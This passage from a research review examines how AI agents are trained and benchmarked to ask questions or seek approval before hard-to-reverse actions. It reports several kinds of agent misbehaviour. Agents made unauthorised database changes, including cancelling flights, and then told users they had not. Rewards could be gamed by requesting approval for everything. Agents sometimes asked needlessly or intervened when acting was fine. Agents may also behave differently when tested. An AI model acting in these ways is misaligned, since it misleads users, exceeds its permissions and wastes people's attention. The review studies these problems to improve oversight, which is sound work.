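In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means and then gives the right figure.

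The gain rewards only questions that the agent actually asks, so the researchers added a reward for deciding whether to ask. On a request labelled ambiguous, the agent earns 0.3 if it asks and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for going ahead. The accuracy of the final answer counts as well. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 finance questions, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer:

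| What the training rewarded | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Also the gain from replies | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Also the decision to ask, but not the gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The decision reward mostly taught the model when to ask, and the gain made its questions more useful. The figure for clear requests is worse than it looks because only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 220 clear ones. It asked less often outside its training domain, asking about 6% of the questions in one general-knowledge test and 9% in another.

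Freezing the copy that scores the replies mattered. When the model in training scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may be chance.

CIGAsk deals only with answering questions, where nothing the model does beforehand has to be undone. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (ICML, 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues applied a similar reward to customer service agents that use tools. They left the agents unchanged and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to ask questions on their behalf. The clarifier's reward is higher when the customer's reply makes the customer's true goal more probable. The reward is zero if the clarifier stays silent, and it can be negative after a useless exchange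 because irrelevant text makes the goal harder to predict.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier only on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Without it, the agents succeeded in 23.6% of tasks on average. They report that the clarifier raised this average by 3.7 percentage points, although the gains they list for the five agents average 3.4. The clarifier added only 0.3 steps per task.

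In the weakest setup studied in detail, an agent built on Qwen3-8B, training cut the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. Better questions could hardly have raised it further, because the agent succeeded in only 18.0% of tasks even with the customer's full instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent that gained most, improved by 6.4 points with the trained clarifier and by 6.3 with a larger untrained one. For that agent, training reduced the number of questions (0.7 per task instead of 2.7) but barely affected success.

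As Deng and colleagues let the clarifier ask more questions, the average success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distract the agent.

A more basic problem for commitments is that the clarifier considers a question only after the agent has made a tool call and received the result. This works if the call fails harmlessly, as in the paper's main example, but asking after a reservation is gone doesn't help the customer.

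### Teaching an agent when it knows enough

An agent also has to decide when to stop asking and act. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models to make that decision, mainly in medical diagnosis. They simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and had another model attempt a diagnosis 50 times after each answer. When a single answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they labelled the conversation "stop". They then replaced the last question with a less useful one, so that the success rate stayed below 30%, and labelled that version "continue".

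Each pair differs in only one exchange, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. In the researchers' examples, a model with ordinary training became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whether or not it had the key fact.

The model trained on pairs reached more correct diagnoses than one that stopped after the same average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which were outside its training data. Liu and colleagues also added written explanations of each decision to the training examples. When models had to tell complete conversations from incomplete ones, the original model was right 57% of the time, a model trained on pairs alone 85%, and a model trained on pairs with explanations 66%. However, the explanations made the model's stopping decisions steadier over a conversation.

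The same technique could teach an agent when to commit. A developer could write two trajectories that differ only in whether the owner has said where her data may go. The agent should open the database account if she has, and ask her if she hasn't.

CaRT's stated objective also penalizes delay. A correct diagnosis after t steps is worth γᵗ, where γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.95, it is worth 0.77 after five questions and 0.60 after ten. However, this discount doesn't affect the training labels, which depend only on success rates. It would also penalize extra questions equally whether a wrong diagnosis meant a useless cream or an unnecessary operation.

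### Checking each action at run time

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and check its tool calls. *CASEL*, published in October 2026, starts from a call's risk r, its chance of error times the consequence, and compares up to six responses: going ahead, verifying, trying the action in a sandbox (an isolated copy), asking the user to clarify, requesting approval and refusing. For each response m it calculates

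J(m) = γₘ × r + λ × k(m) + μ × q(m)

and picks the lowest result. Here γₘ is the share of the risk that remains after the response, k is the computing cost, q is the burden on the user, and λ and μ are weights. Reversibility determines which responses are available. A sandbox, for example, is never available for an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a call has a 20% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so r, their product, is 0.18. With weights of 0.02 and 0.015 and the paper's other settings, going ahead scores 0.18, verifying about 0.10 and requesting approval about 0.06. Approval scores lowest, so CASEL requests it. If the consequence is only 0.05, CASEL goes ahead.

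The researchers tested this in a simulation with trajectories of 20 actions. All the rules below except "no checks" had the same computing cost:

| Rule | Trajectories with a serious error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the actions most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest risk r | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
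| CASEL with verification as the only check | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a limit on total risk | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Considering consequences roughly halved serious errors compared with considering uncertainty alone. The simpler rule based on r prevented slightly more errors than CASEL but needed 45% more approvals. In another test, 10% of actions lacked information about what the user wanted. Asking about those actions cut serious errors from 18.5% to 8.4% with the same amount of compute.

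A limit on total risk made matters worse, because once the agent had reached it, the system used its checks on harmless late actions. This weakens the case for using a running total to catch commitments, though the simulation doesn't test that directly, since none of its actions makes an earlier one harder to undo.

The results also depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, including that approval removes 96% of the risk. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands, even early in a session. At that rate, approval in the example above would score about 0.20, which is worse than going ahead. CASEL would verify the call instead.

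A cut-off for acting can also fail to carry over from one model to another. *Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents*, another ICML study, gave three models instructions for moving around a simple grid. Some of the instructions were ambiguous, contradictory, invalid or empty. On a set of calibration tasks, the researchers looked for the cut-off that let the agent act on as many normal instructions as possible while keeping wrong commitments on the others below 5%, with a margin for chance. On new tasks, the chosen cut-offs met that target for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Having the model control every step used far more text and didn't improve its decisions about when to commit. The agent could only act or hold back, so the study doesn't show how well it would have asked questions.

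### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how they want models to handle missing information. In an October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the concept of value of information. For actions that are hard to undo, OpenAI relies on a more general instruction to control side effects while filling in details.

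In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. If a user sets no spending limit, for example, whether the model asks when it should depends largely on the judgment it learned in training.

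Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a company overspending on software. The agent should probably get human approval before it cancels subscriptions or moves to cheaper plans. Those changes take away something the company already uses, but starting a subscription can be just as hard to reverse later, even though it looks harmless at the time. When Anthropic published the framework, Claude Code had to ask before changing code or systems. Auto mode later replaced most of those requests with automatic review.

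Written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, but warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. A developer that wants models to check in before making commitments therefore has to train and test for that specifically.

### What a reward for timely questions would need

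The experiments give good evidence that models can learn to ask better. Three teams improved models' questions using different rewards, and CaRT improved decisions about when to stop asking. However, the models were small (1.7 to 32 billion parameters), and all the users were simulated.

None of these training rewards includes reversal cost. CASEL accounts for reversibility through a rule that a developer sets. Like other checks on single calls, it would probably let the coffee company's agent open the database account. SGP, a method that Li, Wu and Meng compare with theirs, lets a developer steer a model with a cost coefficient. The coefficient can raise or lower the penalty for asking questions, but it doesn't raise the penalty for getting an early commitment wrong.

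A reward could include reversal cost by charging the agent for everything the user ends up paying:

reward = value of the finished work − fees − a × actions − q × questions

Here a is the cost of an action and q the cost of a question. The simulated owner has preferences the agent can't see, and if it chose the wrong host, it has to pay for the move or deliver something worth less to her. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she wants a different host. Moving at step 60 costs 300 dollars, keeping the wrong host costs her 600 over time, and a question costs 10:

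| What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Asks before opening the account | $10 |
| Asks at step 60 and moves if necessary | $10 + 30% × $300 = $100 |
| Never asks | 30% × $600 = $180 |

A reward that penalizes both questions and redone work doesn't need a separate term for timing, because a late question leaves more work to redo. It would also teach the agent not to ask about a report's title, which takes almost no work to change.

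The reward for asking has to count the rework that a question prevents. If a developer instead multiplied the information gained from a question by the work needed to reverse course at the moment the agent asks, the agent would get more reward by building first and asking later, because the work to undo grows as the agent builds.

Training tasks would also have to run long enough for later work to depend on early choices. They would need incomplete requests, with gaps whose consequences range from minor to serious, as well as complete requests where asking wastes time. Because the reward comes only at the end, a good question at step 3 may get little of the credit. The developer could run the task twice from that point, once with the question and once without, and base the question's reward on the difference in results. *CLEAT* already compares asking with proceeding in this way.

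Developers still have to judge how heavily to penalize questions and mistakes. If the penalty for asking is too low, the agent will bother people constantly, and if it is too high, the agent will guess. The same mistake would also need a different penalty when the agent works for a freelancer than when it works for a hospital.

### Will real users know the answer?

In these experiments, the simulated user always has the missing information. HiL-Bench stores an answer for every gap, and CIGAsk's simulated user is told exactly what the person wants. Deng and colleagues also gave their simulated user the whole goal, but had it reveal details only in reply to specific questions, because a very helpful user would let the clarifier earn rewards with vague ones.

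Zhou's sessions with people showed that real users are less reliable. An agent trained with perfect users may overestimate what a question will achieve, and it gets no practice with an owner who hasn't decided yet. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their methods with such users, as do Li, Wu and Meng.

Rewards based on the reply are better suited to fixing this. Under HiL-Bench's reward, an agent would still receive 0.3 for asking about a real gap if the user didn't know the answer, while a reward for information gained would be little or nothing. Developers could therefore include users who are undecided, forgetful or wrong in training. They would also have to reward what the agent does next, such as taking the monthly plan until the owner decides.

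### Will agents hand decisions back?

An agent that is rewarded for asking may stop making decisions it could make itself. HiL-Bench discourages this somewhat because it deducts 0.1 for a question about something in the files, which doesn't address any missing information. Information-gain rewards discourage it less because they compare the information the model has before and after the reply, without accounting for what it could have found by reading. An agent can therefore earn more by asking the owner a question before opening the files than by asking it afterwards, even though the files might have made the question unnecessary.

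There is some evidence that training can make agents ask too many questions. CIGAsk's full reward raised the share of clear requests that the model asked about from 4% to 26%, and CaRT's conversations tended to get longer when Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning. But training doesn't always have this effect. Deng and colleagues' clarifier asked fewer questions after training, and the agents did better.

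If a reward penalises wrong choices only when the user hasn't approved them, the agent can avoid every penalty by getting her approval for everything, including choices she wanted it to make itself. The reward should penalise a wrong choice even if she approved it. Asking for approval then increases the agent's expected reward only when she is likely to spot a mistake.

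## How to measure whether an agent checks in before a commitment

A developer who trains an agent to ask before it commits needs to test whether the agent asks more when a wrong choice would be hard to undo, and whether it asks in time. Counting questions isn't enough, because an agent can raise the count by asking about trivial things. Counting finished tasks also falls short, because it doesn't distinguish a good question from a lucky guess.

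### What a benchmark would have to do

A benchmark for this purpose needs four features:

1. It varies the reversal cost while the ambiguity stays the same. If the costly tasks are also the vaguer ones, an agent that reacts only to vagueness will seem to react to cost.
2. Costs persist and grow. If the agent picks the wrong database host at step 3, the mistake has to be there at step 60, with more work resting on it.
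3. Each question has a price. Otherwise the best strategy is to ask about everything.
4. The record shows whether the question came before the commitment or after it.

Each of the four features appears in at least one of the benchmarks described below, but none of these benchmarks has all four. Another benchmark may already combine them, since new agent benchmarks come out often.

### The closest paired design

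*AgentAbstain*, published in July 2026, comes closest in its use of pairs, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the stored data, and that detail decides whether the agent should act. In one task the agent has everything it needs, while in the other it should refuse or ask because, for example, a required value is missing or two records contradict each other.

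An agent gets a pair right only if it acts in the first task and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts passes every first task and fails every second one, so it gets no pairs right. An agent that always refuses does the reverse and also scores zero. Averaged over individual tasks, both would score 50%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability a gets a pair right with probability a × (1 − a), which is at most 25%.

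Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Gemini passed more of the tasks in which it should act (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus), while Opus passed more of those in which it should hold back (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). All 17 models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Each model ran each task only once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

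The scoring also covers the order of events. A program checks the list of tool calls to see whether the agent made the critical change, and a language model judges the agent's final message. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. These agents would look careful if judged by the final message alone. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, the agent made the change and then told the user it hadn't, or otherwise worded its message as a refusal.

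Most of these agents could have stopped in time. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown it.

The agents were no more careful when a task would have changed stored data or sent something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that only required a report. But the two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how hard an action is to reverse.

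*AgentAbstain* has gaps as a test of whether agents check in before commitments. It counts a failed pair the same whether the agent wrote a wrong report or sent an unauthorised $500 payment. It gives a refusal as much credit as a good question. Nobody answers the agent's questions, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have used the answers. It also leaves out long tasks in which risk builds up gradually.

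### Benchmarks that vary what is at stake

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the ambiguity of a request and the consequences of a mistake. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task involved in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a program or restarting a service. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of "blast radius". At the lower level, the action affects a contained area, while at the higher level it affects a shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

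The agents acted in 65.5% of runs at the lower level and 64.0% at the higher. How clearly the request identified its target mattered far more. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were safe when the request named a unique target, but only 8.6% when the reference was vaguest and fitted several candidates.

This result is weaker evidence that agents ignore reversal cost than it looks, because only the wording changed between the two levels. The files and services behind the request were identical, so an agent that inspected them would have found no extra danger. The models were also mostly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran with confirmation prompts switched off.

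Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, got a different result. Twelve pairs of cases vary whether the action can be undone, and another twelve vary the stakes. In one reversibility pair, the user asks the agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Ten models each judged whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Making the action irreversible lowered the share of "act" responses by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points.

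Changing only one thing within a pair is hard. A later review found that 13 of these 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's measured response to higher stakes from 42 points to 12 and raised Claude Opus 4.8's to 100. With only 11 pairs left, neither figure is reliable.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly conflict. Ji and colleagues had agents do the work, while in the main part of Pochampally's study the models judged an action that someone else had proposed.

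*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning for simulated robots, varies reversibility more cleanly. It gives each irreversible task a twin with the same layout, obstacles and rewards, so any difference in performance must come from irreversibility. In one pair, the robot can drift into a drain. The drain's pull is stronger than the robot's motor in the irreversible version and slightly weaker in the twin, so the robot can get out of the second drain. An equivalent for the coffee company's agent would be two tasks with the same hosts, prices and features, except that customers can export everything with one command in one task and can't export anything in the other.

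### Benchmarks with prices or lasting consequences

Dong and colleagues penalize each question and vary the stakes, from guessing an animal to diagnosing a patient. But the model's uncertainty also differs between these tasks, so the comparison doesn't keep ambiguity fixed.

Zhou's planning tasks label each missing fact with its regret, which is how much worse the plan is if the agent never learns that fact. This is the most direct measure of whether agents ask about what matters. However, it scores the plan an agent submits, not the later work that comes to depend on an early choice.

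That growth occurs in long simulations. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days, and its mistakes show up later as lost customers and a damaged reputation. *OutfitterBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep earlier commitments workable as they decide how to use limited resources. Simulations like these could test check-ins if they included an owner who answers questions at a price.

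| Benchmark | Reversal cost varies, ambiguity fixed | Costs grow | Questions have a price | Order of question and commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | No | No | No, but needless stops fail the pair | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues | In the wording only | No | No | Records questions only in runs without an action |
| Pochampally | Yes, but about half the pairs change more | No | No | Records whether a run ends in a question |
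| Dong and colleagues | Stakes vary, but so does the task | No | Yes | Questions always come first |

### A four-cell design

This hypothetical benchmark uses invented numbers. The coffee company's agent must choose between two database hosts. In the clear tasks, a note in the shared files names the host the owner wants. In the ambiguous tasks, nothing does, and the agent guesses wrong 30% of the time. Changing the host later costs 20 dollars if only a few queries depend on it, and 2,000 dollars if years of corrected records and dozens of charts do. Asking the owner costs 10 dollars, and the owner always answers correctly.

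Combining the two differences gives four tasks. The request is worded the same way in all four, so the agent has to work out from the files and its own plan how much work a mistake would take to undo. If the prompt included a warning that the choice was hard to reverse, the test would mainly measure whether the agent follows a hint.

| What the agent does | Clear, $20 | Clear, $2,000 | Ambiguous, $20 | Ambiguous, $2,000 | Mean cost | Ask-F1 |
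|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | 0.67 |
| Never asks | $0 | $0 | $6 | $600 | $151.50 | 0 |
| Asks only if ambiguous and costly | $0 | $0 | $6 | $10 | $4 | 0.67 |
| Asks whenever ambiguous | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 | $5 | 1.00 |
| Asks only if ambiguous and cheap | $0 | $0 | $10 | $600 | $152.50 | 0.67 |

An agent that never asks loses 606 dollars over the four tasks, nearly all of it in the ambiguous, costly one. The lowest-cost agent asks only in that task and accepts an average loss of 6 dollars in the ambiguous, cheap one.

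Ask-F1 gives some of these agents the same score. It combines precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves). The four tasks contain two real gaps, so an agent that always asks has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2, for a score of 0.67. An agent that asks only in the ambiguous, costly task also scores 0.67, with a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2. So does one that asks only in the ambiguous, cheap task, although it costs the owner slightly more than an agent that never asks. The agent that asks only about the two gaps scores highest, but it costs her a dollar more per task than necessary.

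HiL-Bench avoids this problem because every gap in it is critical, so weighting them equally makes sense. But for the same reason, it can't show whether an agent distinguishes a $20 mistake from a $2,000 one.

Mean cost also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose 97 of 100 tasks are clear, two are ambiguous and cheap, and one is ambiguous and costly. Never asking now costs an average of $6.12 per task, while always asking costs $10. The ranking of the two agents has reversed, although neither has changed its behaviour. A benchmark should therefore report the cost in each cell and let users apply their own mix.

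It could also score the two ambiguous tasks as a pair, as *AgentAbstain* does, and count the pair as correct only if the agent goes ahead when the commitment is easy to undo and asks when it is hard to undo. An agent that always asks or never asks would then score zero.

Rare, expensive mistakes also make the results noisy. If 30% of guesses are wrong and each wrong guess adds 2,000 dollars, the average is 600 dollars, and estimating it to within 100 dollars takes more than 300 runs. Scoring each guess by its expected loss requires fewer runs. If 70% of owners in this situation want host A and 30% want host B, choosing A without asking adds 600 dollars every time, and choosing B without asking adds 1,400.

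The pages an agent reads may also make some ambiguity harmless. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of tasks such as scheduling a meeting or choosing a flat. In some, the user's preferences are unclear but one option is acceptable under every reading, so the agent should act. Models often intervened anyway. A fuller version of the four-cell design should include such tasks, such as one where either meaning the owner might intend by "customers" leads to the same host.

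### Letting the cost grow

A fixed cost of 2,000 dollars doesn't account for timing. In a longer version of the task, the program that runs the benchmark would log when the agent chose the host, which later steps used it, and when the agent checked in. It would then penalize the agent for any rework, as the reward proposed earlier does.

Researchers could measure what it would take to fix a mistake at each point in a run by copying the run at several steps, giving each copy the owner's answer, and adding up the money and rework needed to finish correctly. This adapts the timed-answer method of Gulati and colleagues to measure money and rework as well as success. Huang and colleagues already use similar copies to train CLEAT.

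*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) suggests a way to use such copies to find when it is too late to ask. It estimates a programming run's chance of success from successive points in the run, and uses these estimates to find the step that did most to decide the failure and a later point of no return. In four of its runs, the decisive steps were 6, 6, 9 and 26, and the point of no return followed 32 to 55 steps later. That left plenty of time to correct course, but there was little warning. Two of the runs never produced an explicit sign of failure, and in another the first sign came 24 steps after the point of no return.

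An agent that waits for an error message before it asks would often ask too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes judging an agent's uncertainty signal partly by its "earliness", meaning whether it triggers while recovery is still possible. A benchmark could report the share of necessary questions the agent asked before the first dependent step, the share it asked after that step but before the point of no return, and the share it asked later or never.

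Setting the reversal costs takes some judgment. The starting value can come from *POLAR* scores or from a registry like the one *Can You Undo It?* (2026) evaluates, since both describe whether a single action is reversible. How much the cost grows from there has to be worked out from the task.

### Why pass@3 misleads here

Several of the studies in earlier sections report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. For an agent that chooses the right host half the time, pass@3 is 87.5%. This is a useful measure for drafts, because a user can look at three versions of a chart and keep the best. It is misleading for commitments, because the benchmark resets the environment after each attempt, while a real commitment is hard to undo.

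If each wrong host costs the owner $2,000, three attempts produce 1.5 wrong commitments on average and cost her $3,000. Even if she stops after the first success, she can still expect 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 wrong commitments, which cost $1,750. The chance that all three attempts succeed, 12.5%, is a better measure of the agent's reliability.

Pass@3 also hides most of the benefit of asking. In the ambiguous, costly task, an agent that guesses is right 70% of the time, so its pass@3 is 97.3%, compared with 100% for an agent that asks. The scores differ by less than three points, but the expected cost is $600 for the agent that guesses and $10 for the one that asks. A benchmark for commitments should report the average cost of a single attempt and repeat runs only to make that average more precise.

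### Simulated users

Simulated users tend to answer too well, so Zhou adjusted the simulated operator to match the recorded sessions with people. This is more convincing than telling a language model to be forgetful, but it requires new sessions for each kind of task.

The simulated user's replies also affect the score. When agents in Pochampally's study stopped to ask a question, the researchers always replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents then made the tool call in 97.5% of cases after simple permission questions, but in only a third after questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question about when to act. A benchmark with fixed replies can therefore penalize an agent for asking a sensible question that the simulated user failed to answer. Busy people do reply "yes" when asked to choose between two options, so the test should include some replies like this,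 but the score should separate the agent's mistakes from the user's.

Scores can depend on whose view they represent. In one task from Li and colleagues' browser benchmark, a simulated, cost-conscious user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent a freelancer an offer. One agent stopped to let her check the price. The automatic checker gave it 0 out of 1 because it hadn't sent an offer, and the user, who still wanted to hire someone, gave it 2 out of 5. She gave 5 out of 5 to another agent that also stopped before sending the offer.

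### Model judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an agent behaved well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers. One judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database in only 56.2%. Its consistency came mostly from passing conversations that ended politely.

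Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, for instance by cancelling a reservation against the airline's rules. As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed six. When its prompt included the airline's or shop's rules, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered fully correct.

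A simple program caught all 11 without using a language model. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether the log contains one. Its perfect score is less impressive because Im defined the 11 cases partly by the presence of a change that the task did not call for. In all, the people judged the agent's decision to change or not change the data to be wrong in 53 conversations. The program caught 24 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the rules, caught 34. In most of the cases the program missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

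A benchmark for check-ins should use a program to read the exact order of events from the log, and check the choice itself against the owner's stored preference. It needs a model judge only to decide what a question was about, a narrower task on which researchers can compare the judge with people. Ji and colleagues used a judge only to sort runs without an action into questions, refusals and other stops. The judge agreed with a human reader in 85 of 100 cases, and the reader found seven of the other 15 unclear.

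People don't fully agree on when an agent should check in. The three students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios all agreed on only 79 of the 156. This is a reason to score an agent by how bad the consequences of its choice were, not by whether the choice matched a label.

### Contamination and shortcuts

Once tasks are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. *AgentAbstain* includes a program that generates new environments and pairs, and three reviewers rated 94% to 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. New tasks prevent an agent from repeating memorized answers, but if they all come from the same generator, the agent may still learn patterns in how that generator builds tasks.

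After looking at his own benchmark, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that asks whenever certain risky words appear. The rule agreed with the human labels on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But in the 48 pairs where one important feature changed, the rule's decision changed in only nine. The four-cell design partly guards against this kind of shortcut because the request has the same wording in every cell. The wording of the files would need the same care, because if only the costly tasks contained the word "contract", an agent could learn to ask whenever it saw that word.

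### Agents that behave differently when tested

Pochampally also gave models 48 of his scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten models stopped to ask less often than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user something in only 4.2% of its tool-use runs. The tool-use version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Whatever the cause, a questionnaire about when to ask may be a poor guide to what an agent does at work.

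Small differences in the set-up can matter as much as the model. Rewording the same decision changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. Ji and colleagues found that one OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in the company's own Codex software but in 10.5% in another harness. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, a prompt that encouraged questions made models ask about fully specified tasks as well as ambiguous ones. A prompt that discouraged questions often led models to choose a default without saying so. Neither prompt made models reliably better at telling ambiguous tasks from fully specified ones.

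A benchmark should therefore test the agent in the harness people use, with working tools, and repeat the tasks under several prompts. The most informative result is how much more often the agent asks in the ambiguous task that is costly to reverse than in the ambiguous task that is cheap to reverse. If the tasks look like a test and the agent becomes more cautious in general, both rates rise and the difference may change little. The difference can still be misleading if the agent recognises only the costly task as a test, so that task's files and prices should be realistic.

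### How to set the price of a question

The four-cell design assumes that a question costs 10 dollars, but the best strategy is the same at any price between 6 and 600 dollars, which is to ask only about the costly gap. Below 6 dollars, the agent should ask about both gaps, and above 600 dollars it should never ask. A benchmark can report results at several prices to show where the ranking of agents changes.

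A single price also treats all questions alike. Wang and colleagues charge separately for the interruption, the time it takes to answer and the delay to the work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a surcharge for questions that are demanding or unjustified, such as asking a shopper for a price that is on the product page. It then subtracts the total from the reward for the task:

U = R − λ × A

Here R is the reward, A is the amount of user attention used, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. The researchers set the surcharges before they collected people's judgments, so those judgments are a real test of the measure.

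People's behaviour could be another guide. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), the effect of uncertainty on whether people asked for clarification depended on how bad a wrong action would be, and a model with both factors fit their choices better than a model with either alone. But the experiment didn't vary the downside of asking, so it can't show how much weight that downside should get.

The answer to a question can help with later tasks as well as the current one. If the coffee company's owner tells the agent that customer data must stay in the country, that answer will also help with later suppliers. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) scores web agents over a series of tasks for the same user, adding up the benefit and subtracting the cost of questions and of risk. It counts a question as unnecessary only if the answer doesn't help with any task in the series. A benchmark that ends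 after one task would subtract the full 10 dollars for the question about customer data but count only the first use of the answer.
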